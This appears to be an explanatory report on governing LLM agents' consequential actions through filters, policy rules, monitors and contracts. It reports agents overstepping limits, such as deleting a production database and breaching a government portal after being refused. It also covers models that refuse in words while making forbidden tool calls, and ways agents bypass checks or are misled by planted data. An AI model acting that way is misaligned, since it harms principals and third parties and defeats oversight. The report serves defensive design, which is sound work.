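# Controlling consequential actions of software agents: filters, rules, identity, trust and promises

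## What a software agent does and which of its actions are consequential

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal someone has set. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, which produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into requests to other programs. Companies use such agents to answer customers, write and install code, process documents and pay bills. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Security engineers also call the agent itself a principal, because they use the word for anything that makes a request.

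Software made automatic payments long before agents existed. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that agents differ in who settles the details. An engineer can read the code of a conventional payment service and list every call it can make. Nobody can make that list for an agent, because the model chooses the action and composes its details at runtime, using whatever tools it has. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds controls for agents, and their paper offers design reasoning without measured results, though the point about the list doesn't depend on measurements.

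People can govern what agents do in five broad ways: by filtering the text that enters and leaves the model, enforcing fixed rules in ordinary code, checking identity and delegated authority, relying on a record of past conduct, and having agents make promises or commitments that others can check. The industry calls filters and rules together "guardrails". All five approaches matter most for actions that do serious damage when they go wrong. Where each can be applied depends on how an agent works.

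### The agent loop

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the outcome.

1. The principal, or someone working for it, gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pay the supplier invoices that fall due this week".
2. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, passes the model that instruction together with a description of the available tools and any earlier results. The model produces text. Some of it may be a message or a plan. Some of it may be a tool call, which is a structured request to another program: "pay", "delete" or "send", with parameters such as an account number, an amount and a date.
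3. The harness picks out the tool call and sends it to the program concerned, for instance a bank's payment service, a database or a mail server.
4. That program carries out the request. Money moves, a record disappears, a message leaves.
5. The program returns a result, such as "payment accepted" or an error. The harness adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the loop starts again until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

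Reid and colleagues treat the loop as the defining feature of an agent. They exclude models that answer one prompt and stop, as well as fixed sequences of prompts, because neither can change course in response to what happened. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in such loops, but agents built on language models can take on more kinds of task. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) add memory to this description. The agent keeps a short-term memory for the current task and a long-term store that it can search later, so a false entry stored in March may affect a tool call in May.

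The model itself only produces text. Every effect on the outside world, such as moving money or deleting a file, happens when the harness or another program acts on that text, so a check can be placed in between. Words such as "plans" and "chooses" need similar caution. Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they leave open what process lies behind that output. The later question of whether an agent can promise anything starts from the same usage.

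### Where a check can stand

An enforcement point is a place in the system where a person or a program can stop an action before it takes effect. The loop has four such places, followed by one more where a check can still help.

The earliest place for a check is the input text. A check here reads everything on its way to the model, including the principal's instruction, invoices, web pages, incoming mail and the results of earlier tool calls. Nothing has happened yet, so blocking leaves nothing to undo. But the model has not yet produced anything, so whoever sets up the check has to guess from the input what the action will be.

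The next place to check is the model's output text, before a customer sees it or the harness acts on it. This catches an insult or a leaked password well enough. But a tool call is usually just a few fields and numbers, so a check can infer little about tone or intent from it.

An agent's action first takes a definite form at the tool call. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that the question to ask at this point is nearly always about the parameters, such as whether the agent may email this recipient, move this amount or read this class of record. A network setting that lets an agent reach the payment service does not determine which payments it may make. The harness can also include an approval checkpoint, where the loop waits until a person agrees.

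Oswal and Cadeddu consider running such a check inside the agent's own process, as many firms do, the weakest arrangement in common use. One fault can disable both the agent and its check, and the same team maintains both under the same pressure to ship. They propose a separate service that must approve each call, but they acknowledge its drawbacks. Every action must wait for the service's answer, and if the service fails and the system refuses whatever it cannot check, the agent's legitimate work stops too.

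The resource can also refuse or delay a request. For example, a bank can hold a transfer, and a database can delay a deletion. A check at the resource covers every request, including those that never went through the harness where the firm put its other checks. However, the resource's owner is often a different company from the agent's principal, and that company may know little about what the agent was supposed to be doing.

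Logs, alarms and the monthly reconciliation of accounts come after the action has taken effect. Oswal and Cadeddu consider a decision made at that point a report rather than a control. Still, someone who reads the log soon enough may be able to reverse the action or stop the agent before its next one, though in one of the two incidents below nobody read the log for nearly two months. A signed record that outsiders can verify is also useful in a dispute.

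### What makes an action consequential

An agent working on software may make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, most of which read a file or run a test. Few principals would put every call through every check, so the checks have to go on the calls where a mistake would be serious.

One way to find those places is to grade the agent. Lazer and colleagues use five levels, from a system that returns one fixed answer to one request (level 0) through tools with preset logic (level 2) to an agent that plans, acts and learns continuously (level 4), and they assign a greater security risk to each higher level. The scale is useful for describing whole systems but is a poor guide to single actions, because a level 4 agent that tidies up test files can do less harm than a simple level 2 script with access to the payroll.

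Grading the action makes more sense. A consequential action is one whose effects are large, hard to reverse, legally binding or borne by third parties. The size of an effect is the loss that would follow if the action were a mistake and nobody corrected it. How reversible it is depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake, how quickly and at what cost. An action is legally binding when it changes what somebody owes or is entitled to, as accepting an offer does, and an agent's words can bind the company that runs it. Third parties are people and organisations other than the principal, most of whom never agreed to deal with an agent.

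Four everyday actions show how the features come apart.

| Action | Size of loss | Can anyone undo it? | Legal effect | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a test file | A few minutes' work | Usually, from a copy | None | None |
| Deleting a production database | Up to the whole business | Depends on backups and on the provider | Indirect: the owner may break contracts with its customers | Everyone who relies on the records |
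| Refunding 60 euros | 60 euros | Only if the customer sends it back | May settle the customer's claim | Rare |
| Sending an email | Depends on the content | No | Depends on the content | Depends on the content |

It is easy to judge whether an action is consequential when the choice is between deleting a test file and deleting a production database (the one a running business depends on). The two tool calls may look almost identical, since both consist of "delete" plus an identifier, and the difference lies in what the identifier points to.

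The definition is too broad if any one of the four features is enough to make an action consequential. Deleting the test file would then count if the file had no copy, because the deletion would be irreversible, even though little would be lost. Each feature therefore needs a threshold, and irreversibility has to count in proportion to what is lost. The principal must set these thresholds, and two sensible firms may set them differently.

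One wrong refund of sixty euros does little harm to most companies. But if a support agent misreads a policy and refunds ten thousand customers overnight, the company loses 600,000 euros through calls that were each trivial. The size of an action therefore has to be judged across the whole run of actions as well as for each call. Emails cannot be classified by type, because a meeting reminder, an offer to sell a warehouse and a message with the customer list attached all go out through the same "send" tool, and none of them can be recalled. Whether an email is consequential depends on its recipient and content, which is the point Oswal and Cadeddu make about parameters.

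Distinguishing the four features is useful because each calls for a different remedy. A limit on amounts addresses size but does not stop an email from revealing a secret. A two-day delay before deletion addresses irreversibility but does little for customers who cannot access their records during those two days.

### Two incidents from 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, one call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups, and some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect cars. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30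 hours. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote at first that three months of reservations were gone, but by the following Monday he had confirmed that the data was back.

Much of this comes from Crane, a customer harmed by the incident who had already contacted lawyers. The provider's account agrees with his on the central facts. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had been working on an unrelated problem and treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. Press coverage emphasized a written apology in which the model listed the safety rules it had broken. The apology is weak evidence about causes, because the model produced it afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation. It does suggest that the model had been instructed not to run destructive commands,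 and no program outside the model enforced that instruction when the call went out.

Abdelwahab adds that a customer who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent's request went through the programming interface, where deletion took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announces the same 48 hours for both routes. The same call by the same agent was thus much harder to undo on 24 April than a week later. Classifying actions by reversibility therefore requires checking both the resource and the route to it, and checking again when the provider changes something. The deletion still did harm even though the data was recovered, because the rental firms had already gone through a weekend without their bookings.

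The second case involved a government website rather than a customer's own systems. On 23 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website that Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's researchers had set the agent to work on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its capabilities. The agent asked for certain data and was refused, but it got into the portal's internal systems anyway, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal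 server.

According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the agent took aggregate statistics and internal files, and the government believes that it reached no personal information. The loss was small, but the incident was consequential because the copying cannot be undone and because all of the harm fell on an agency that was neither OpenAI's customer nor a party to the test. In September ministers also spoke of legal consequences, though not contractual ones, and the official review recommended considering a reform of criminal law for serious misconduct.

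A check made after an action has taken effect can be slow. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI found it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity. It took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox meant for reports of software flaws. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted to a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had fallen short. He said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, and that this had allowed it to report another improper access to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. The federal government has since accepted the review's recommendations, including a duty on AI companies to report such incidents, but Infobae notes that its statement gives no deadlines or penalties.

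Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens. The Medicare portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that agents had reportedly entered by September, and The Straits Times adds that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same parliamentary hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found nothing similar involving Australian sites. The contrast between the two cases is more useful for designing controls than their number. The resource at Railway accepted a request that it might have held back, whereas the one in Australia refused the agent but did not stop it.

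### A payment to the wrong account

In both incidents, an agent did something nobody had asked for. An agent that does just what its principal wants, but acts on one false fact, is a harder test for any control.

A firm lets an agent pay its suppliers up to 50,000 euros per payment. The agent is about to pay an invoice for 48,000 euros that is due next month, and the supplier offers 200 euros off for early payment. The invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived, but a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank account number, so the money will go to a different account.

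The payment is plainly consequential by the definition above. The sum is large for most firms. The firm may be able to recall a bank transfer in the first hours, but once the fraudster has moved the money on, there is usually little left to recover. The mistake also harms someone outside the firm, because the supplier remains unpaid. The firm will normally still owe it the 48,000 euros.

Nothing looks wrong in the agent loop. The model reads the invoice, finds the discount and produces a tool call with an amount, a date and an account number. The bank carries out the payment, the model receives "payment accepted", as it would after a correct payment, and the agent marks the invoice as settled. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software work, where a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Here the error may surface only when the supplier writes to ask where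 its money is.

Early payment makes this worse because it leaves less time for somebody to notice the changed account. The firm could gain 200 euros from the discount but lose about 48,000 to fraud. If it could recover none of the loss, the discount is worth taking only when the chance that waiting would expose a fraud is below about one in 240, or 0.4 per cent. An agent whose instructions mention discounts but not this risk will always take the discount.

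Better alignment would not solve the problem either. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent, one whose aims fully match its principal's, needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while authority is a property of the setting in which a firm deploys the model. The payment agent fits their argument because it is trying to do what the firm wants.

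The five approaches differ in what somebody has to establish before the call goes through. A content filter checks whether the text is acceptable, and the invoice and the tool call contain only ordinary business wording. A rule allows the action if it meets a stated condition, and the sum here is under 50,000 euros. An identity check establishes who is asking and with whose authority, and the request comes from the firm's own agent, which the firm authorised to pay suppliers. Trust and reputation depend on how the agent has behaved so far, and its record is good. Promises and commitments concern what the agent has undertaken to do, and this agent has promised to pay only genuine suppliers.

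## Content filters: judging the text around an action

A content filter is a classifier that reads text going into or out of a model, scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score is too high. The classifier is often a language model itself, in which case engineers call it a guard model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard model as an auxiliary model that runs beside the main one and assesses its inputs or outputs without modifying that model. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team.

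Two other safeguards work inside the main model. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, so the same model chooses an action and decides whether to refuse it. Companies write instructions into the system prompt, the text that the harness gives the model at the start of every session. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database seems to have had such an instruction. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, warn companies not to rely on the system prompt, because people can persuade a model to ignore it. "The model is never the control," they write in guidance that Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises. A filter still works when the main model ignores its prompt, but it covers only the text routed through it.

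### Labels, scores and thresholds

To build a filter, engineers collect examples of text and label each one harmful or harmless, usually under fixed categories such as self-harm or hate speech. The security company Sangfor trained the filter it put into production in March 2026 on about 200,000 records. Sangfor's own security staff wrote most of them to clients' requirements, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). A classifier learns from such examples to score new text between 0 and 1, as an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful.

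Someone then chooses a threshold *τ*, and the filter blocks a text *x* if its score *p(x)* is greater than *τ*. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this choice from training, which teaches the classifier which texts are riskier. The threshold sets how much evidence it takes to block a text. Lowering it catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. A filter's performance is therefore described by both the share of harmful text it catches (its recall) and the share of harmless text it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate).

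Many newer guard models for chat write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. To test whether this helps, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained one guard with the reasoning and one without it on the same examples. The reasoning did not improve accuracy, and leaving it out reduced computation by a factor of about 100. The version without reasoning, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and reached an average F1 score of 82.9 out of 100 on public benchmarks. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of a filter's alarms that are correct). Na adds that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

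Specialised text is harder for filters to judge. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports how much harmful text several guards catch in finance, medicine and law when the threshold is set so that they wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of the harmful prompts and 48.1% of the harmful responses. It did better in finance, at 48.3% and 67.3%. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) attributes gaps in filters' coverage to their fixed categories and the limited supply of labelled examples. Determined adversaries can also evade filters, so results on ordinary text overstate how well filters stop deliberate attacks.

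### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Chat filters and most refusal training focus on words, but an agent does its damage through tool calls. Two studies from 2026 measured how often a model that declines a request in words still takes the action.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked them for things their role forbade, such as patient records. Some system prompts were neutral, some contained safety reminders and some encouraged tool use. Ordinary code checked every tool call against a list of forbidden ones, and another program searched the model's final reply for a refusal. In one of the 17,420 usable runs, the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling the tools that fetched and exported the records.

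Even with safety reminders in the prompt, models both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs with forbidden requests under that prompt. The share was larger among only the runs in which the model refused. By model, it ranged from 1.0% to 31.3% of those runs across the six models. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

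Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a model that looked up a record and then declined to share it would fail. The tests also date from February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a tighter comparison on five openly available models. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three that made the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure. They counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, so its general readiness to refuse could not distort the result. With tools available and no added pressure, 10% to 52% of those requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe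 calls on 52% of the ones it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, partly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

Safety reminders narrowed the gap in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal that accompanies refusal in chat and found it weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. However, the requests in the versions with tools also named those tools, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools available.

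Both studies measured the models' refusals rather than the performance of a filter. Their results still matter for deciding where to place a filter, because one that checks only the final reply would pass a polite refusal after the model had already made the tool call.

### Filters that read tool calls and histories

Some newer guards judge an agent's whole history, which researchers call a trajectory. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, each example contains the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, with a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". *AgentDoG* (2026) evaluates guards with instructions that count a history as safe if the agent refused or ignored a malicious request, whereas a chat filter might flag the same history for its malicious words. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard improved after retraining on records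 of agents using computers, and attributes the improvement to examples labelled as whole histories. To prevent harm, such a guard has to run before each tool call.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a filter of this kind in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Read-only operations and edits to files inside the project go through without review. Most other tool calls go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and the second is a slower check, with written reasoning, that re-examines whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something.

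Anthropic published further results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises their results.

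| Test of auto mode | Tester | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% | Not measured |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | 17% | Not measured |
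| 253 actions under ambiguous permission | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 19.8% |

The tests used different versions of the filter, and 17% of 52 is only nine actions. Ji and colleagues also counted everything that auto mode let through, including actions that by design never reach the classifier. Even so, the filter did worst where harm depended most on what the user had permitted. Anthropic found the same when it examined its own misses. In most of them, the classifier had correctly recognised a dangerous operation, such as a deletion, but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

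### How many alarms are real

Most of a filter's alarms are false even when its error rates look good, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter flags 95 of the 100 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106.

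In general, if *r* is the share of harmful actions that a filter catches, *f* the share of harmless ones it flags and *π* the share of all actions that are harmful, then

share of alarms that are real = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

When *π* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms, whereas halving the false-positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless action in 10,500. Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-positive rate for auto mode and found that it missed 17% of harmful actions. Those rates would give 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so about 2% would be real. The rate of 100 harmful actions in a million is an assumption. With 1,000 in a million, about 9% of the original filter's alarms would be real.

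If a person spends two minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms, finding the 95 harmful actions takes 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so reviewers learn from experience to approve.

Anthropic has some evidence that this happens. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

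Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They were also answering routine requests for permission rather than a filter's alarms. But low stakes alone would not explain why they did worse as the session went on. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that people read what they are approving when the question seems worth their time.

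Auto mode avoids most of this review by sending a blocked call back to the agent with the reason, so it can try another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. This suits programming, where there is often another route to the same result. When a firm's filter blocks a genuine supplier payment, there is no other route, and the supplier goes unpaid unless someone reviews the payment.

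### When the text does not settle the matter

The main objection to content filters is that they receive only text, while whether an action is harmful often depends on facts outside the text. Two situations can produce exactly the same text even though the action is harmful in one and harmless in the other. A filter has no basis for treating them differently, so whichever verdict it gives is wrong in one of them. More training can only teach it which situation is more common, so even a well-trained filter cannot settle such cases.

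Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, provide good evidence that you cannot tell from an operation alone whether it is permitted. Each of their scenarios keeps the operation fixed, including its amount and recipient, and changes only the evidence about permission. For example, an agent may issue a refund while its delegation is active but not after somebody has revoked it. Qwen3Guard looks for fixed categories of harmful content, and a refund does not fall into them whether or not it is permitted. In the tests, it allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

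The same experiment weakens the second premise. Two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, received the evidence together with instructions to judge authorization, and both got all 160 cases right. Defenders of filters can therefore reply that "only text" is not much of a limit, because engineers can give a filter the tool call, the history and records from other systems. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

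Yan and colleagues propose labelling each piece of text with its source. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line telling the agent to pay account C. A guard that checks the payment as a whole finds nothing unusual. If the guard also receives these labels, it can detect that the user never authorised account C.

Extra evidence helps only if the filter interprets it correctly. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access policies. A policy engine, which evaluates permissions in ordinary code, had supplied the right answers. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of the requests correctly, but Safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted ones. Requiring both models to approve a request removed the larger model's only wrongful approval, but also blocked 171 permitted requests that it had allowed. Extra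 text can also lower performance, as it did when Anthropic showed its classifier the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Leaving out the results also protects the classifier from text that an attacker may have planted in them, but the classifier then cannot tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

In the payment case, where a fraudster has changed the account number on a genuine invoice, the text looks ordinary and the firm did ask for the payment. That request alone might be enough for some filters to allow it. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every test call when the instruction came from the user. The history adds little, since it shows the agent copying an account number from an invoice, as it does every week. Marking the source shows that the number came only from the invoice. But if the firm lets its agent take account numbers from invoices,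 the same is true of every genuine payment, so the filter would have to block all of these payments or none.

The firm's own supplier records are more useful. If they still list the old account number, a filter that receives them can detect the mismatch and stop the payment, although a few lines of ordinary code could compare the two numbers just as well. The mismatch does not prove fraud, because suppliers do change banks. If the fraudster has already persuaded someone to update the supplier record, the invoice, the record and the tool call all show the same wrong account. A filter could then stop the payment for the right reason only if it also received account details from a source the fraudster does not control, such as the supplier's bank.

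## Rules enforced outside the model

A rule is an explicit condition, such as a match between the account number on an invoice and the supplier record, that ordinary code outside the model checks before permitting or denying an action. The same inputs always produce the same decision, and an engineer can read the rule and work out in advance which requests it will permit.

### The parts of a rule-based guardrail

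A rule-based guardrail has a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point checks a description of the requested action against the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". The enforcement point then forwards or blocks the request. In a payment system, the decision point might be a policy engine and the enforcement point a gateway between the agent and the bank's payment service. Separating them lets a firm change its rules without changing the payment software.

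Most security engineers recommend default deny, which blocks any action that no rule permits. Whoever writes the rules then has to foresee every useful action, which is no easier than foreseeing every harmful one, as they would have to if actions were allowed by default. But mistakes do less harm under default deny, because somebody soon complains when a useful action is blocked. When actions are allowed by default, the rule writers may not discover that they forgot a harmful one until it does damage.

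These rules can't stop an action that bypasses the check. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces the requirement that every action be checked to Anderson's 1972 idea of a reference monitor, a component that intercepts every event the policy covers, blocks any that would violate it, and resists tampering.

Agents make this requirement hard to meet because they can act in many ways besides ordinary tool calls. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths from a model's output to an effect and identifies which of them each common type of control covers. A gateway in front of web-based tools reliably covers one path, and the permission checks built into a harness cover five. Five paths cross no check above the kernel, the core of the operating system. These include a background program that the agent starts and that outlasts the tool call, and a job that the agent hands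 to a scheduler for later.

A check in the kernel should cover 13 of the 15 paths, but it works with low-level events such as "this process opened this file", so it can't interpret an amount or a supplier's name. Real products also cover less than they should in theory. In tests by Toyoda and colleagues, eight of 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, bypassed ActPlane, a kernel-level control. The tests exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of their coverage figures come from analysing the designs.

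For the payment agent, the gateway is the right place to check amounts and accounts. But if the agent can also run code and find the password for the bank's website, it can pay without using the gateway. The firm can prevent this by letting only the gateway hold the bank credentials and by blocking other network connections, which worked against direct connections in the guardscope tests.

### A payment policy

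Toyoda and colleagues list Cedar and Open Policy Agent among the policy tools used in current agent gateways. Cedar is a policy language from Amazon, and Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine with its own language, Rego. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The following pseudocode follows that structure.

```
# amount rule
permit payments_agent to pay
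    when amount <= 50,000 euros
    and  goods_received(invoice)

# account rule
forbid anyone to pay
    unless account == supplier_record.account

# waiting rule
forbid anyone to pay
    unless supplier_record.account is at least 14 days old
    or     the supplier has confirmed the account by phone
```

The amount rule permits the 48,000-euro payment to the fraudster's account because it is under the limit and the goods have arrived. Whether the payment goes through then depends on the supplier record.

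| Supplier record | Account rule | Waiting rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still lists the old account | Blocks | No objection | Deny |
| Fraudster had it changed last week | No objection | Blocks | Deny |
| Fraudster had it changed three weeks ago | No objection | No objection | Permit |
| Supplier really did change banks last week | No objection | Blocks | Deny |

With the amount rule alone, the policy would permit the payment in all four cases. The waiting rule catches a recent fraud but also delays payments to some honest suppliers. The delay does little harm here, because the firm risks losing only the 200-euro discount. A fraudster who waits long enough still gets paid, unless the supplier notices the change in the meantime.

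The policy also needs facts that come from outside the agent. The engine checks whether the goods have arrived, how old the account entry is and whether anyone has phoned the supplier. If it takes these facts from the agent's tool call, it is only checking what the model wrote. The gateway should therefore fetch them from the warehouse system and the supplier database, and the phone call should go to a number the firm had before the account changed.

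### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Improving the rules can't remove every limit on enforcement. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what a monitor can enforce if it only observes a system's steps and halts the system when the next step would violate a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or what it might have done instead.

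Schneider represents an execution *σ* as a sequence of steps, and a policy as a test that a set of possible executions passes or fails. A monitor of this kind can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold.

1. It must be possible to judge each execution by itself. There has to be a test *P(σ)* that does not depend on other executions.
2. If a partial execution *τ* fails the test, every continuation of *τ* must fail too. The system might stop right after *τ*, so the monitor can't let *τ* pass in the hope that later steps will put things right.
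3. If an execution fails, it must fail after some finite number of steps. Otherwise there is never a moment at which to halt it.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which rule out a specific bad event. For example, the monitor can enforce "The agent never pays an account that is missing from the supplier record" by halting the agent just before the forbidden payment. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. The agent might still pay an invoice tomorrow, however long it has gone unpaid.

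Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety property. Schneider notes that a maximum waiting time for a resource is a safety property, while a guarantee of eventual access is not. "No approved invoice stays unpaid for more than 30 days after it falls due" is therefore a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce it, because halting the agent neither pays the invoice nor extends the deadline. Schneider accepts that some safety properties can't be enforced by such a monitor. A more powerful monitor that can insert its own actions could pay the invoice at the deadline, but because it would be making payments, it would need the same checks as the agent.

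One of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, is a policy that forbids executions in which a customer pays and the seller never delivers. A monitor has to allow or block the payment before it can observe whether delivery follows, so the most it can enforce is the stricter rule "no payment before delivery". A firm that has to pay in advance therefore needs a reason other than the monitor to expect the goods.

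A monitor that judges each execution by itself also cannot enforce policies that depend on comparing executions. One example is a rule that a confidential figure must not influence an agent's offer to a supplier. Checking compliance requires knowing what the agent would have offered if the figure had been different, which a single run doesn't show. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) treats agent guardrails as monitors in Schneider's sense and argues that, for this reason, they cannot resolve some questions about an agent's purpose.

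### Rules written for each task

A fixed policy for a payment agent is manageable because the agent has one job. A general assistant might book a flight and later reconcile accounts, and a fixed policy that covers both tasks is too loose because during each task it also allows actions that only the other needs.

In AgentSpec, people write the rules in a compact format, giving each one a trigger, a condition to test and a response. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates AgentSpec and similar runtime monitors as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps.

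Progent uses a language model to write the rules. The model reads the user's request, limits which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and can revise those limits as the agent works. For "pay this week's invoices", it might let the agent use the payment tool up to a certain amount. According to *APEX* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and eight other institutions, systems like Progent leave a gap because they don't restrict how the agent arrives at a permitted argument. An attacker can plant an account number in a document the agent is allowed to read and get the agent to use it in a permitted payment.

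APEX tries to close that gap with a contract. It works as follows.

1. Someone registers each tool once, recording its inputs, its outputs and whether it can affect the outside world.
2. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract, which does not change afterwards. The contract lists the permitted effects and, for every argument of each effect, where the value may come from. For a payment, the account number might have to come from a particular field of the supplier record.
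3. While the agent works, APEX keeps receipts of its tool calls and their results.
4. When the agent proposes an effect, APEX traces each argument back through the contract and the receipts, and refuses the effect if it can't reconstruct the proposed values.
5. APEX also plants decoy values in places where a legitimate run would never pick them up. If a decoy turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information that it shouldn't have, and APEX refuses the action.
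6. After a refusal, APEX tries to repair the action, then hands the remaining work to a fresh agent, and gives up only if that fails too.

APEX is a hybrid under the definition of a rule used here. Scripts enforce the contract and limit the available choices, but a model writes the contract and helps match evidence to its clauses.

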